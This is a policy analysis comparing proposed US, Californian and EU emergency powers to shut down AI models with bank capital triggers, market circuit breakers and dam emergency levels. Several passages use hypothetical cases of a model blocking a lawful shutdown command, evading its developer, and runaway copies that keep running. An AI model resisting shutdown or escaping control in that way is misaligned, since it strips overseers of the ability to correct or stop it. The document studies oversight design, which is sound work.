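A developer can shorten the first stage by applying early. If it applies on day 1 and the Secretary decides on day 31, the provisional order lapses on day 38, a week after the decision. If the developer never applies, a final order can follow as soon as the ten days end.

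Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one expires. In the slowest case, that leaves five days after the hearing decision. If the Secretary misses the deadline, the developer can switch the model back on, and a second provisional order would need materially different facts. Official delay therefore helps the developer, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act it helps the government.

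The FRONTIER Act also requires each order to state what would end it. The Secretary must rescind the order once those conditions are met or the risk has gone. A developer can apply for rescission at any time and must get an answer within 14 days.

Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional claims until the Secretary issued a final one. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a timetable within ten days of the filing. The model would stay off during the case unless the court decided otherwise.

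In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for language on containing models, according to Kelley. A revised version of the bill appeared in November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that it would create an Office of AI Security, extend incident reporting to cover model deception and critical infrastructure, and add civil penalties for near misses. Those penalties could discourage honest reports, though much depends on whether they apply to the near miss itself or to hiding it.

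### The routes through a judge and the European Commission

Under Anthropic's draft, an outside evaluator that found a qualifying risk would have 72 hours to report it. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge to stop the model, because it couldn't do so itself. The judge wouldn't defer to the department or the evaluator, and the model would stay in use until the judge ruled.

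In urgent cases, US federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing the other side. The order usually lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. But the government would need its evidence ready on the first day, and the judge might have to assess a dispute about model testing that specialists can't settle.

The European Commission already has broad power, but its procedure suits slower problems. It can demand documents from a developer and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requesting any of these measures, it may open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments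 that the Commission then makes binding.

The EU Act sets no deadlines for these steps and has no separate emergency procedure for general-purpose models. Its reporting rules require reports "without undue delay", which the Code of Practice turns into fixed periods. Developers that have signed the Code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A company can challenge a Commission decision in court, but the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it.

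### What the government has to prove

The AI Kill Switch Act requires proof of a past event. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the power is for systems that "could cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's emergency clause does not apply on that basis.

Suppose an assessor finds that the filters on a popular model don't stop it from helping novices make a dangerous pathogen, though nobody has tried to use it that way yet. In a separate case, a model running a warehouse blocks a lawful shutdown command for an hour, and the only result is some late parcels. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow an order in the warehouse case but not in the pathogen case. The FRONTIER Act would probably do the reverse, since late parcels fall far short of a catastrophic risk.

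The FRONTIER Act's "imminent" condition is weaker than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or huge losses. The risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. On this reading, the Secretary could act in the pathogen case on the day the assessor reported it, without showing that any attacker was interested.

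A developer would argue that this reading makes the word "imminent" useless, because nearly every catastrophic risk that exists is present. Courts usually try to give each word in a law some effect, and the section's heading refers to emergencies. But courts also tend to follow a definition when a law supplies one, so the Secretary probably has the stronger argument, although using the word "present" in the bill could have avoided the dispute.

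The emergency power also doesn't require the Secretary to weigh benefits against risk, as a licensed assessor must. The Secretary only has to find that the risk exists and is present or impending. A model could therefore pass its assessment and still qualify for an emergency order. This may be deliberate, since a government might learn something an assessor didn't know, but the text doesn't require the Secretary to have new information.

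Critics have also called the power too narrow. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that everything in the bill "with actual teeth" applies only at the level of catastrophic risk. A model that kept breaking into small companies might never reach that level. In that case the government could rely on reports, assessments and fines, but could not issue an emergency order.

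Anthropic's draft requires considerably more, because the government must also rule out every alternative to a block. In the pathogen case, the developer could propose a better filter, and the government would have to prove that the filter wouldn't work. That could take weeks of testing, and the developer could then propose another filter.

The texts also differ in how sure the decision-maker has to be. At a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary has to show "adequate evidence", which the bill doesn't define. US contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending a company from government work, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. That is lower than the usual standard in civil cases, where a claim must be more likely true than not. An official who thought it 40 per cent likely that a model's safeguards had failed might meet the lower standard but would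 fail the civil one.

The district court would then ask whether a final order was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Judges who apply that standard look for a reasonable explanation and can uphold a decision they wouldn't have made themselves. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would decide the question afresh. The same test results could support an order under one text but not the other, even though both use a threshold of 50 casualties.

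### California's proposal and the SAFE AI Act

On 18 November, California's government recommended giving the state the power to order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency", in the Governor's words. The recommendation comes from a report that the state's Government Operations Agency developed with four outside experts. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds the condition that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

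Neither account defines an emergency. The refusal condition is more specific and would protect companies that cooperate, but it could also delay intervention. In July, OpenAI hadn't yet connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, so it hadn't refused to contain them. A company that keeps trying repairs that don't work isn't clearly refusing either. The legislature could solve this by letting the state act when a company refuses or fails to contain a model within a stated number of hours.

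Other recommendations would help officials learn of an emergency sooner. The report recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they could shut their models down. The state would also consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies choose their own auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

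California legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". The July text of the federal FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents, but it doesn't list shutdown orders. California might therefore keep the power to stop a model but lose the power to demand the information it needs to decide when to do so. State attorneys general could partly fill this gap by signing up to receive the federal reports. According to Bureau of AI, the November revision would make federal law a floor for the states, and if so the problem may disappear.

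The SAFE AI Act, a separate federal proposal, exists only as an outline. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released it on 19 November and were still asking experts for comments on the legislative text. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and allow states to go further. Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The announcement doesn't define that phrase, which could mean that people are about to be hurt or that the danger already exists. The FRONTIER Act has the same ambiguity.

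Bureau of AI describes California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" as standards of judgment, and warns that whoever holds the power will have to interpret them under pressure. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that industry safety frameworks have no consistent approach to escalation, and that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

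A general phrase is useful in a law because nobody can list every future emergency. But the law can also give examples that always qualify, such as a model that is still attacking an outside network after its developer has tried to stop it. Officials could then act immediately in the obvious cases and debate only the others.

### Penalties for ignoring an order

A company that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day under the AI Kill Switch Act, and up to $10 million a day for each violation under the FRONTIER Act. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day. If most of that came from one model, paying either fine would cost less in the short run than switching the model off. Its maximum EU fine, 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover, would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue.

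The FRONTIER Act adds a criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully violates an order or directs someone else to. The prison term is probably the stronger deterrent, since executives can't pass it on to shareholders. A court would also have to issue an injunction once the government showed a violation, without requiring the usual proof that money couldn't repair the harm.

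The AI Kill Switch Act has a loophole that its drafters probably didn't intend. A violation that results from "a technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The clause would make sense for a faulty report, but read literally, it also covers a shutdown mechanism that fails when the order arrives. A company could therefore leave a dangerous model running for four weeks and owe no penalty.

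### Measures short of shutdown

Switching off a model can hurt people who depend on it. Suppose 300 hospitals use one model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, and officials order it shut down at midnight because it was helping strangers write malware. The hospitals did nothing to prompt the order, but their pharmacists have relied on the model for two years, and the night shift is too small to check every prescription by hand.

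Both federal bills allow narrower orders. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials have to consider requiring developers to build a range of controls:

- slowing the model down, or limiting its users or computing power
- disabling one of its abilities
- moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version
- suspending it or shutting it down.

Under the bill, officials must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but only when they write the rules on what controls developers must have. The clause on emergency orders requires only that the action be proportionate to the incident. An official in a hurry could consider how bad the incident is and forget to consider what the order would disrupt. Moving the infrastructure test into the emergency clause would be a simple improvement.

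Under the FRONTIER Act, an order can cover particular users, purposes or channels, or apply only while certain safeguards are missing. The Secretary could therefore close a model to the public but leave it available to hospitals. Each order must include a timetable for compliance, so the Secretary could also give hospitals three days to change systems, but nothing requires the Secretary to consider hospitals when writing an order.

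An earlier version of a banned model may be the most practical backup because it would usually remain legal. An order under the FRONTIER Act also covers models made by modifying the banned one and later models trained substantially on its outputs, unless the order exempts them. The earlier version may still be unsafe, however, because it may have the same fault.

Narrow orders work best against misuse, where the developer still controls the model and can decide whom it serves. They are a poor response to a loss of control, because limiting customer accounts won't contain a model that is evading its developer. Officials may then have to stop every copy they can reach. The FRONTIER Act helps by binding anyone who knows of the order and works with the developer to keep the model running, which could include a data centre.

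Preparation can make a full shutdown less dangerous. Bureau of AI advises companies to record how to disable each important system, who can do it, how long it takes and what stops working downstream, and then to practise. California's proposal would require developers to demonstrate this. Hospitals need the practice just as much, because an official who knew they could manage a day without the model would have one less reason to hesitate to order a shutdown.

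### Who should decide

The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act both give the decision to a member of the president's cabinet. The argument for this is that a cabinet member can see classified intelligence, call the company and sign an order the same afternoon, and voters know whom to blame. Neither bill lets another official block the decision. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and can ignore the advice.

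The same features make political misuse easy. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company could issue a provisional order on thin evidence and keep its model off the market for up to 45 days before a court could review the facts. The Secretary can also appoint the hearing officer. The bill requires the publication of final orders but not of provisional ones, so customers and voters might not learn why a product had vanished. Congress would receive a copy within three days, but this is a weak check unless the opposing party controls Congress. If the Secretary threatened a company privately instead of issuing an order, there would be nothing to send to Congress.

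The FRONTIER Act tries to limit misuse by making its emergency procedure the only way any federal actor may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The rule's weakness is that it depends on the grounds cited, so a president who cited foreign espionage could argue that it didn't apply. The export control directive of June 2026 would have broken the rule only if the directive had rested in substantial part on an imminent catastrophic risk.

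A specialist agency or commission could be harder to bully. The California Legislative Analyst's Office describes a proposed state ballot initiative under which a commission would issue emergency orders against "imminent catastrophic harm" and could, in limited circumstances, delay an increase in a model's capabilities. The staff of such a body would learn from many cases, but they would also spend their careers dealing with a few large companies, and some would hope to work for one. A commission that had to vote could split or put off its decision until after another test.

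The design of a procedure can also keep a government from acting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which a federal testing centre must evaluate every frontier model before release. The centre can't block a release, and if it misses its deadline the developer may go ahead. Deadlines like this protect companies from endless review, but when an agency has too few staff to meet them, companies can release models before the evaluation is finished.

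Officials also have personal reasons to wait. If they shut down a model that hospitals use, they get complaints within minutes, but nobody notices if they leave it running and nothing happens, which is the more likely result in any single case. A high standard of proof gives cautious officials a respectable excuse for not acting.

A judge is the best protection against an order issued out of spite, because the government has to show its evidence to someone the president can't dismiss. But judges can't start an investigation and depend on what the parties bring them. Ordinary litigation is also slow. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in the week of 18 November, about 17 weeks after the company disclosed its role. The lawsuit suggests how long a government can take to prepare a case on complicated technical facts, but it doesn't show how fast a court could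 stop a model, because it seeks to hold OpenAI responsible for past conduct.

An automatic rule keeps spite and hesitation out of the decision to intervene. The nearest example in AI is the pause that OpenAI now expects of its staff after the most severe alerts. An automatic pause suits a test run, where a mistake wastes an afternoon, but it would be reckless for a model that millions of people use, since an attacker who learned how to set off the alert could shut the model down. A law could reasonably make small, reversible pauses automatic and let a person decide on larger measures.

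For those larger measures, the best arrangement is probably for an official to issue the order and a judge to review it soon after. Mowshowitz's argument for acting first is persuasive where a mistake can't be undone, and Anthropic's fear of a vindictive government is also reasonable. The FRONTIER Act comes close to addressing both concerns, but 45 days is a long time for one official to have this power over a company without ordinary court review. Restraining orders are a precedent for a shorter limit. If the Secretary had to defend a provisional order before a judge within 14 days, the model would already be off by the hearing, and a Secretary with no evidence would have to find some by then or drop the order.

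## How financial stress triggers have worked

Congress created Prompt Corrective Action in 1991 to stop American bank regulators from hesitating. As a bank's capital (what it owns minus what it owes) falls through a series of fixed levels, its regulator must take increasingly severe measures, ending with closure. Losses reduce capital first, so depositors can get all their money back as long as the bank actually has some capital left.

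### Why Congress wanted a rule

The bank and savings institution failures of the 1980s cost the deposit insurance funds more than $125 billion, according to *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Delay made such failures more expensive. Suppose a savings bank has deposits of $100 million and assets worth $100 million, so its owners have no equity left to lose. They find an investment with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $20 million. On average it loses $5 million, but the owners would keep the gain and the insurance fund would cover the loss, so they have an incentive to invest. A regulator who lets the bank stay open for another year, hoping it will recover, gives the owners time to make investments like this.

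Regulators already had many measures to choose from, and they preferred to work with banks informally. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half the cases, the regulators' efforts neither restored the bank's capital nor corrected the causes of the shortage.

The argument for a fixed rule is that officials often don't act on what they know. Discretion should work better in principle, because it lets an official consider more than the capital ratio. But the bank's owners and local politicians lobby officials, and an official who closes a bank takes the blame for a failure that might never have happened. Congress could make the choice before anyone knew which banks would suffer from it. A rule also helps officials who do want to act. Regulators told GAO that this one had helped states close banks, "often in the face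 of significant pressure to forbear" (GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011)).

### Five levels and a 90-day clock

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's regulation *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), as amended up to June 2026, sets the current levels for national banks. Other federal regulators use the same ratios.

| Category | Total capital to risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital to risk-weighted assets | Common equity to risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio |
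|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised (must meet all) | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised (must meet all) | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised (any one is enough) | Under 8% | Under 6% | Under 4.5% | Under 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised (any one is enough) | Under 6% | Under 4% | Under 3% | Under 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | – | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less |

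Tier 1 capital is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. Common equity is its strictest form, and tangible equity is nearly the same as tier 1 capital. Under risk-weighting, a government bond counts for less than a business loan. The leverage ratio compares tier 1 capital with all assets, without weighting.

Take an invented bank with $1 billion of assets, which count for half as much after risk-weighting, and $60 million of capital, all of it common equity. Its leverage ratio falls as its loans go bad:

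- 6 per cent. The bank is well capitalised, and only the ordinary rules apply.
- 4.6 per cent, after losses of $15 million. The bank is adequately capitalised. It faces limits on the deposits it can take through brokers.
- 3.6 per cent, after another $10 million. The bank is undercapitalised and has to stop paying dividends. It can't open branches or buy companies without approval, its growth is restricted, and it has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital. Any parent company has to guarantee the plan.
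- 2.8 per cent, after another $8 million. The bank is significantly undercapitalised. Its regulator must take at least one measure from a list that includes a forced sale of shares, a cap on the interest it pays depositors and the dismissal of directors. Senior executives can't receive a bonus without permission.
- 1.9 per cent, after another $9 million. The bank is critically undercapitalised. The regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver to wind it up or a conservator to run it.

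Under the U.S. Code, the regulator can extend the 90 days by taking some other action, but only if it documents why this would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures the deposits, agrees. The FDIC's manual *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022) gives the example of a recapitalisation deal awaiting approval. The decision lapses after 90 days unless the regulator makes it again.

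The regulator must appoint a receiver if the bank is still critically undercapitalised, on average, during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it reached that level. The only exception is for a recovering bank, and the heads of both agencies must certify that they don't expect it to fail.

The hypothetical bank still has $18 million of capital when the 90 days begin. If its books are accurate and the regulator closes it promptly, the insurance fund should lose nothing.

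### The rule in the 2008 crisis

The rule had its first serious test in the financial crisis. GAO's 2011 review covers January 2006 to September 2010, when 569 banks fell into one of the bottom three categories. Of these, 270 failed, all causing losses to the insurance fund. Another 25 banks failed without triggering the rule. Only 30 of the 569 were open and out of trouble at the end of the period.

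The median loss was 27.7 per cent of assets for failed banks that had been through the process and 29.1 per cent for those that hadn't. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points of assets, which was not statistically significant. A loss of 27.7 per cent on the invented bank would be about $265 million, although its books showed $18 million of capital. Some of that gap would come from the cost of winding up the bank and selling its assets quickly, and the rest from losses the bank hadn't yet recorded.

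Capital is a lagging indicator because banks can delay recording losses. A builder may stop repaying a loan in March, but the bank can give the builder more time, set some money aside in the autumn and record the full loss the following year. The bank's managers make many of these judgements, and they have an incentive to be optimistic. Overdue and other troubled loans showed the problem much earlier. At the start of 2007 they made up 1.3 per cent of assets at banks that later failed, twice the figure for healthy banks. A year later they made up 4.5 per cent at the banks that later failed and 1.25 per cent at healthy banks.

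Many banks also dropped several capital levels at once. Of the 270 that failed after triggering the rule, 40 per cent were already significantly or critically undercapitalised when they first triggered it. One bank that GAO studied had been on its regulator's watch list since December 2007 but did not trigger the rule until September 2009, when it was already critically undercapitalised. It later failed.

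The watch lists worked fairly well. Regulators had listed more than 80 per cent of the failed banks that GAO checked, and the median time between listing and failure was 631 days. But half of a group of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009 faced no enforcement action until the last 180 days before they failed. That share fell to about 22 per cent for later failures. Officials were free to act before capital ran low, but early in the crisis they often waited, as they had in the 1980s.

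These figures may understate the rule's benefits, because they leave out banks that raised money early to avoid triggering it. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital for this reason. The 90-day period also gave possible buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which led to higher bids. But the rule clearly hadn't prevented losses to the fund, which was Congress's goal.

GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, such as one based on the quality of a bank's loans, and the regulators generally agreed. They have since raised some of the capital levels, including the tier 1 ratio for a well capitalised bank, which went from 6 to 8 per cent. The regulation in force in 2026 still has no automatic trigger based on bad loans, or on whether a bank could pay its depositors if they all withdrew their money.

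### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023 because its depositors all wanted to withdraw their money. It served technology start-ups, and its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the failure. The bank put much of the new money into long-term, government-backed bonds. These were very unlikely to default, but their market value fell when interest rates rose in 2022.

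Most of that fall did not show up in the capital ratio, because a bank can keep a bond on its books at cost if it intends to hold it until it matures. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, securities made up 55 per cent of the parent company's $212 billion of assets, and 78 per cent of those were in the hold-to-maturity group, which comes to about $91 billion. Their average duration was 6.2 years, so each rise of one percentage point in interest rates cut their value by about 6.2 per cent, or $5.6 billion. The company's accounts put the unrecorded loss at about $15 billion by the end of 2022, nearly as much as its equity of $16 billion.

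SVB's parent company nonetheless reported a common equity ratio of 12 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for similar companies. A bank needs 6.5 per cent to qualify for the top capital category. SVB itself also reported ratios well above every minimum. Losses on bonds need not threaten a bank that can keep the bonds, as the Federal Reserve economists Caglio, Dlugosz and Rezende point out, but withdrawals can force it to sell them.

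On 8 March 2023, the parent company of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise $2.25 billion. About 94 per cent of the bank's deposits were uninsured. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day, for a total of about 85 per cent of its deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review of SVB. California's regulator closed SVB on the morning of 10 March, less than two days after the announcement.

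Prompt Corrective Action could not have responded in time to the run on SVB. Banks report their capital quarterly, and SVB's latest figures were 68 days old when the run began. A bank must tell its regulator about any event that would put it in a lower capital category, but it has 15 days to do so. It then has 45 days to write a plan for restoring its capital.

When Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Federal Reserve supervisors had issued six of them on 2 November 2021, all about whether the bank could raise cash if depositors withdrew their money, and all six were still open 16 months later. Only one of the 31, from November 2022, dealt directly with interest-rate risk. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how the bank handled that risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but had raised them only as advice.

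Supervisors also spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it. They had dropped an earlier one, on information technology, because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it. Staff told the Federal Reserve reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher burden of proof, so they kept gathering evidence. The Federal Reserve's inspector general had found a similar problem in a 2011 review of 35 failed banks, where many examiners saw the main risks but didn't act in time.

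Supervisors did have one way to use the capital rule, which lets them lower a bank's category if its management rating is less than satisfactory and the bank hasn't corrected the problem. The Federal Reserve downgraded SVB's management in August 2022, which probably met that condition. But using this power would only have moved SVB from well capitalised to adequately capitalised, where few restrictions apply. Regulators can't use it to make a bank critically undercapitalised, the only category with a deadline for closure.

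The case is also relevant to AI because SVB changed its own measurements when they showed problems. It had repeatedly exceeded its internal limit on long-term interest-rate risk, and in April 2022 it responded by assuming that deposits would stay longer. When it failed its own tests of whether it could survive a run, it switched to less conservative assumptions.

In 2018, the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for closer supervision of banks from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision for Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Supervisors didn't prepare the bank for the stricter standards as it approached $100 billion, partly because senior officials worried about applying them early. The supervisory team grew from about 8 people to 20 only after the bank had passed the threshold.

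The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that the reviewers had the benefit of hindsight and that they completed the review in less than seven weeks. They were also judging their own institution, but none of them had supervised SVB, and they explicitly blamed their colleagues.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

The automatic halts in US share trading use a much better measure, because the index is public and changes by the second. Exchanges introduced these circuit breakers after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of large companies lost 22.6 per cent in a day. Falls of 7 and 13 per cent each halt trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The halts are meant to give traders time to check the news and find money, but they do not limit how far prices can fall.

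In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, a 7 per cent fall in the index halted trading on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The index finished those days down 7.6, 9.5, 12.0 and 5.2 per cent, so on three of the four days it closed below the level that had triggered the halt. The fall never reached 13 per cent, the next level. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and a 15-minute pause can achieve little more than that.

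Economists have worried that a nearby threshold might pull prices towards it. Investors who fear being unable to sell during a trading halt may sell just before it, pushing the price down to the level that triggers the halt. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out a version of this argument in 1994, and it became known as the magnet effect.

On 27 October 1997, under rules since replaced, US trading stopped for half an hour after the Dow had fallen 350 points. When trading resumed, the index fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the market closed for the day. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt when the market moved 5 per cent and a closure for the day when it moved 7 per cent. Falls triggered both on the first day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when the market was open for only about 15 minutes in total. China then suspended the system.

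It is hard to prove that the thresholds caused this, because a market that has fallen 6 per cent in a morning may well reach 7 per cent anyway. The statistical evidence is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues reported in 2003 that Taiwanese share prices rose faster as they approached the daily upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower one. A group of US exchanges and trading firms that studied the March 2020 halts found little sign of a magnet effect, although it was assessing its own industry's rule and had only four cases. The effect is probably stronger when the levels are close together and the later one closes the market for longer. China's two levels were 2 percentage points apart, and the first two American levels are 6 points apart.

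A similar effect could occur in AI. If a developer expected a government to cap AI-run research once progress reached a certain rate, the developer would have a reason to finish its largest experiments before then.

### Bonds that disappear when a bank weakens

After 2008, European regulators encouraged banks to sell contingent convertible bonds, which absorb losses without any decision by an official. If the bank's ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets falls below a stated level, the bonds turn into shares or the bank writes them off. The bonds pay high interest because the holder can lose everything. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, $6.9 billion of common equity and $3 billion of these bonds, with a trigger at 7 per cent. The write-off cancels $3 billion of debt, so common equity rises to $9.9 billion and the ratio to 9.9 per cent.

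Many of these bonds also have a discretionary trigger, usually called a viability event. It can apply when a regulator decides that the bank would otherwise fail, or when the bank needs extraordinary government support.

Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, had about 16 billion francs of such bonds, with triggers at 7 per cent or, for some, 5.125 per cent. Its deposits fell by 138 billion francs in the last quarter of 2022 as customers withdrew their money. As at SVB, the capital ratio gave no warning of a run. The bank reported a common equity ratio of 14.1 per cent at the end of that year, twice the higher trigger.

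On 19 March 2023, the Swiss government arranged for UBS to buy Credit Suisse, and the financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write the bonds down to zero. FINMA relied on the viability clause, which applied because the state had guaranteed emergency loans to Credit Suisse, and on an emergency ordinance the government had issued that day. Credit Suisse shareholders still received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs. Bondholders were furious, since shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything.

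In October 2025, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled that the write-down was unlawful. It found that no viability event had occurred, because Credit Suisse had met its capital requirements and the state's help had supplied cash, not capital. It also found that the emergency ordinance was not a sufficient legal basis. The court did not decide what should happen to the bonds, and FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court.

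FINMA acted within a weekend, while SVB's American supervisors had failed to act in 16 months. But its discretionary trigger had much the same flaw as the automatic one, because the drafters had written both for a shortage of capital and Credit Suisse ran short of cash. The court ruled on FINMA's order almost 31 months later. Courts can still remedy a financial loss that late because the money can be repaid.

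### What could carry over to AI

The main obstacle to copying the bank rule is measurement. Every insured American bank calculates the same ratios the same way and reports them every quarter, and examiners can check the books. AI developers have no common measure of danger. Reasonable estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated differed by more than a factor of two, even though they covered a single company that had given outsiders access. The thresholds for banks are often only one or two percentage points apart, and regulators using an AI measure that uncertain couldn't tell which threshold a company had crossed.

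Unlike an AI test score, capital also absorbs losses. A bank that raises another $10 million can cover $10 million more in losses, so improving the measure makes the bank safer. A developer can improve its score on a safety test without making its model any safer. The closest equivalent to capital might be insurance, or money that a developer has to set aside, but neither helps much when people die.

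A bank is also easier to close safely than an AI company. The FDIC usually gives insured depositors access to their money within a few days and sells the bank's loans to another bank. If an AI company closed, a hospital that depends on its model couldn't count on anyone to take over the service, and any copies of the model made by thieves or a runaway agent would keep running.

The procedure would be easier to copy than the ratios. Under the bank rule, a regulator who does nothing within the 90 days breaks the law, and one who wants to wait has to give written reasons and get another agency to agree. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a provisional order lapses if the Secretary of Commerce does nothing. That protects companies from an order that nobody can justify, but it encourages the hesitation that Congress tried to prevent in banking. A compromise would be to require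 the Secretary to publish reasons for letting an order lapse.

Governments could also copy the early, mild steps. An undercapitalised bank can't expand freely until its regulator accepts a plan, even without proof that the bank will fail. An AI law could similarly stop a developer from training a larger model if a serious safety finding stayed open beyond a set period, such as six months. This rule would be easier to apply than one based on a measure of danger, because officials can count days more reliably. At SVB, one finding that called for immediate action had been open since June 2020, so a six-month limit would have restricted the bank by December 2020, more than two years before the run. Supervisors might respond by issuing fewer serious findings or closing them too early, so someone outside the agency would have to check a sample.

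When a failed bank costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, bank law requires the regulator's inspector general to report within six months on why the loss happened and how the regulator had supervised the bank. By contrast, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack didn't examine OpenAI's response. A law could require an inspector general to review any serious AI incident, including the company's response and what the government had known and when.

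## How dam, chemical and nuclear triggers have worked

If a regulator closes a bank too late, an insurance fund can still repay depositors, but deaths from a flood or an explosion can't be reversed. The agencies that oversee dams, chemical plants and reactors do set thresholds in deaths, usually starting at one, but mostly to decide which sites need strict rules and which accidents companies must report. They usually close a site because of its physical condition or its operator's conduct.

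### Dam hazard classes and emergency levels

US regulators sort dams into three classes by what would happen if the dam failed, using definitions from the Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety* (1998). The failure of a low-hazard dam would probably kill nobody and would mainly damage the owner's property. The failure of a significant-hazard dam would probably kill nobody either, but it could cause wider economic or environmental damage or cut off essential services. A dam is high-hazard if its failure would probably kill at least one person, even if it would damage nothing else. Some agency definitions used before 1998 allowed up to ten deaths.

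When engineers classify a dam, they count only the deaths that its failure would add. If a flood would drown two people anyway and the dam's collapse would drown a third, the count is one. Engineers leave out the occasional hiker or angler downstream, but they may not assume that residents would evacuate in time, because FEMA doesn't accept emergency procedures as a substitute for sound construction. If a dam's collapse would destroy another dam downstream, the upper dam's class must be at least as high as the lower one's.

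A dam's hazard class depends on the harm its failure would cause, not on its condition, so a new, solid dam above a town gets a higher class than a crumbling one in an empty valley. Hazard classes work like the scope thresholds in AI laws. Regulators use them to set design standards and inspection schedules, but a high class alone doesn't justify draining a reservoir.

Action in an emergency depends on physical signs. Owners of dangerous dams write emergency action plans, for which FEMA's *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety* (2013) recommend four levels. "High flow" means that the river is flooding but the dam is not in danger. The other three levels describe trouble at the dam, and FEMA gives sample signs for each:

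| What people see | Non-failure | Potential failure | Imminent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seepage | A new wet area in or near the dam | The water is cloudy or the flow is growing | The flow passes a set rate |
| Cracks in the embankment | Wider than a set width, but dry | Water is seeping through them | – |
| Sinkholes | – | A new one appears | It is growing rapidly |
| Lake level | – | Within a set distance of the top | Water is flowing over the top |
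| Earthquake | People feel one near the dam | It visibly damages the dam | Water escapes out of control |

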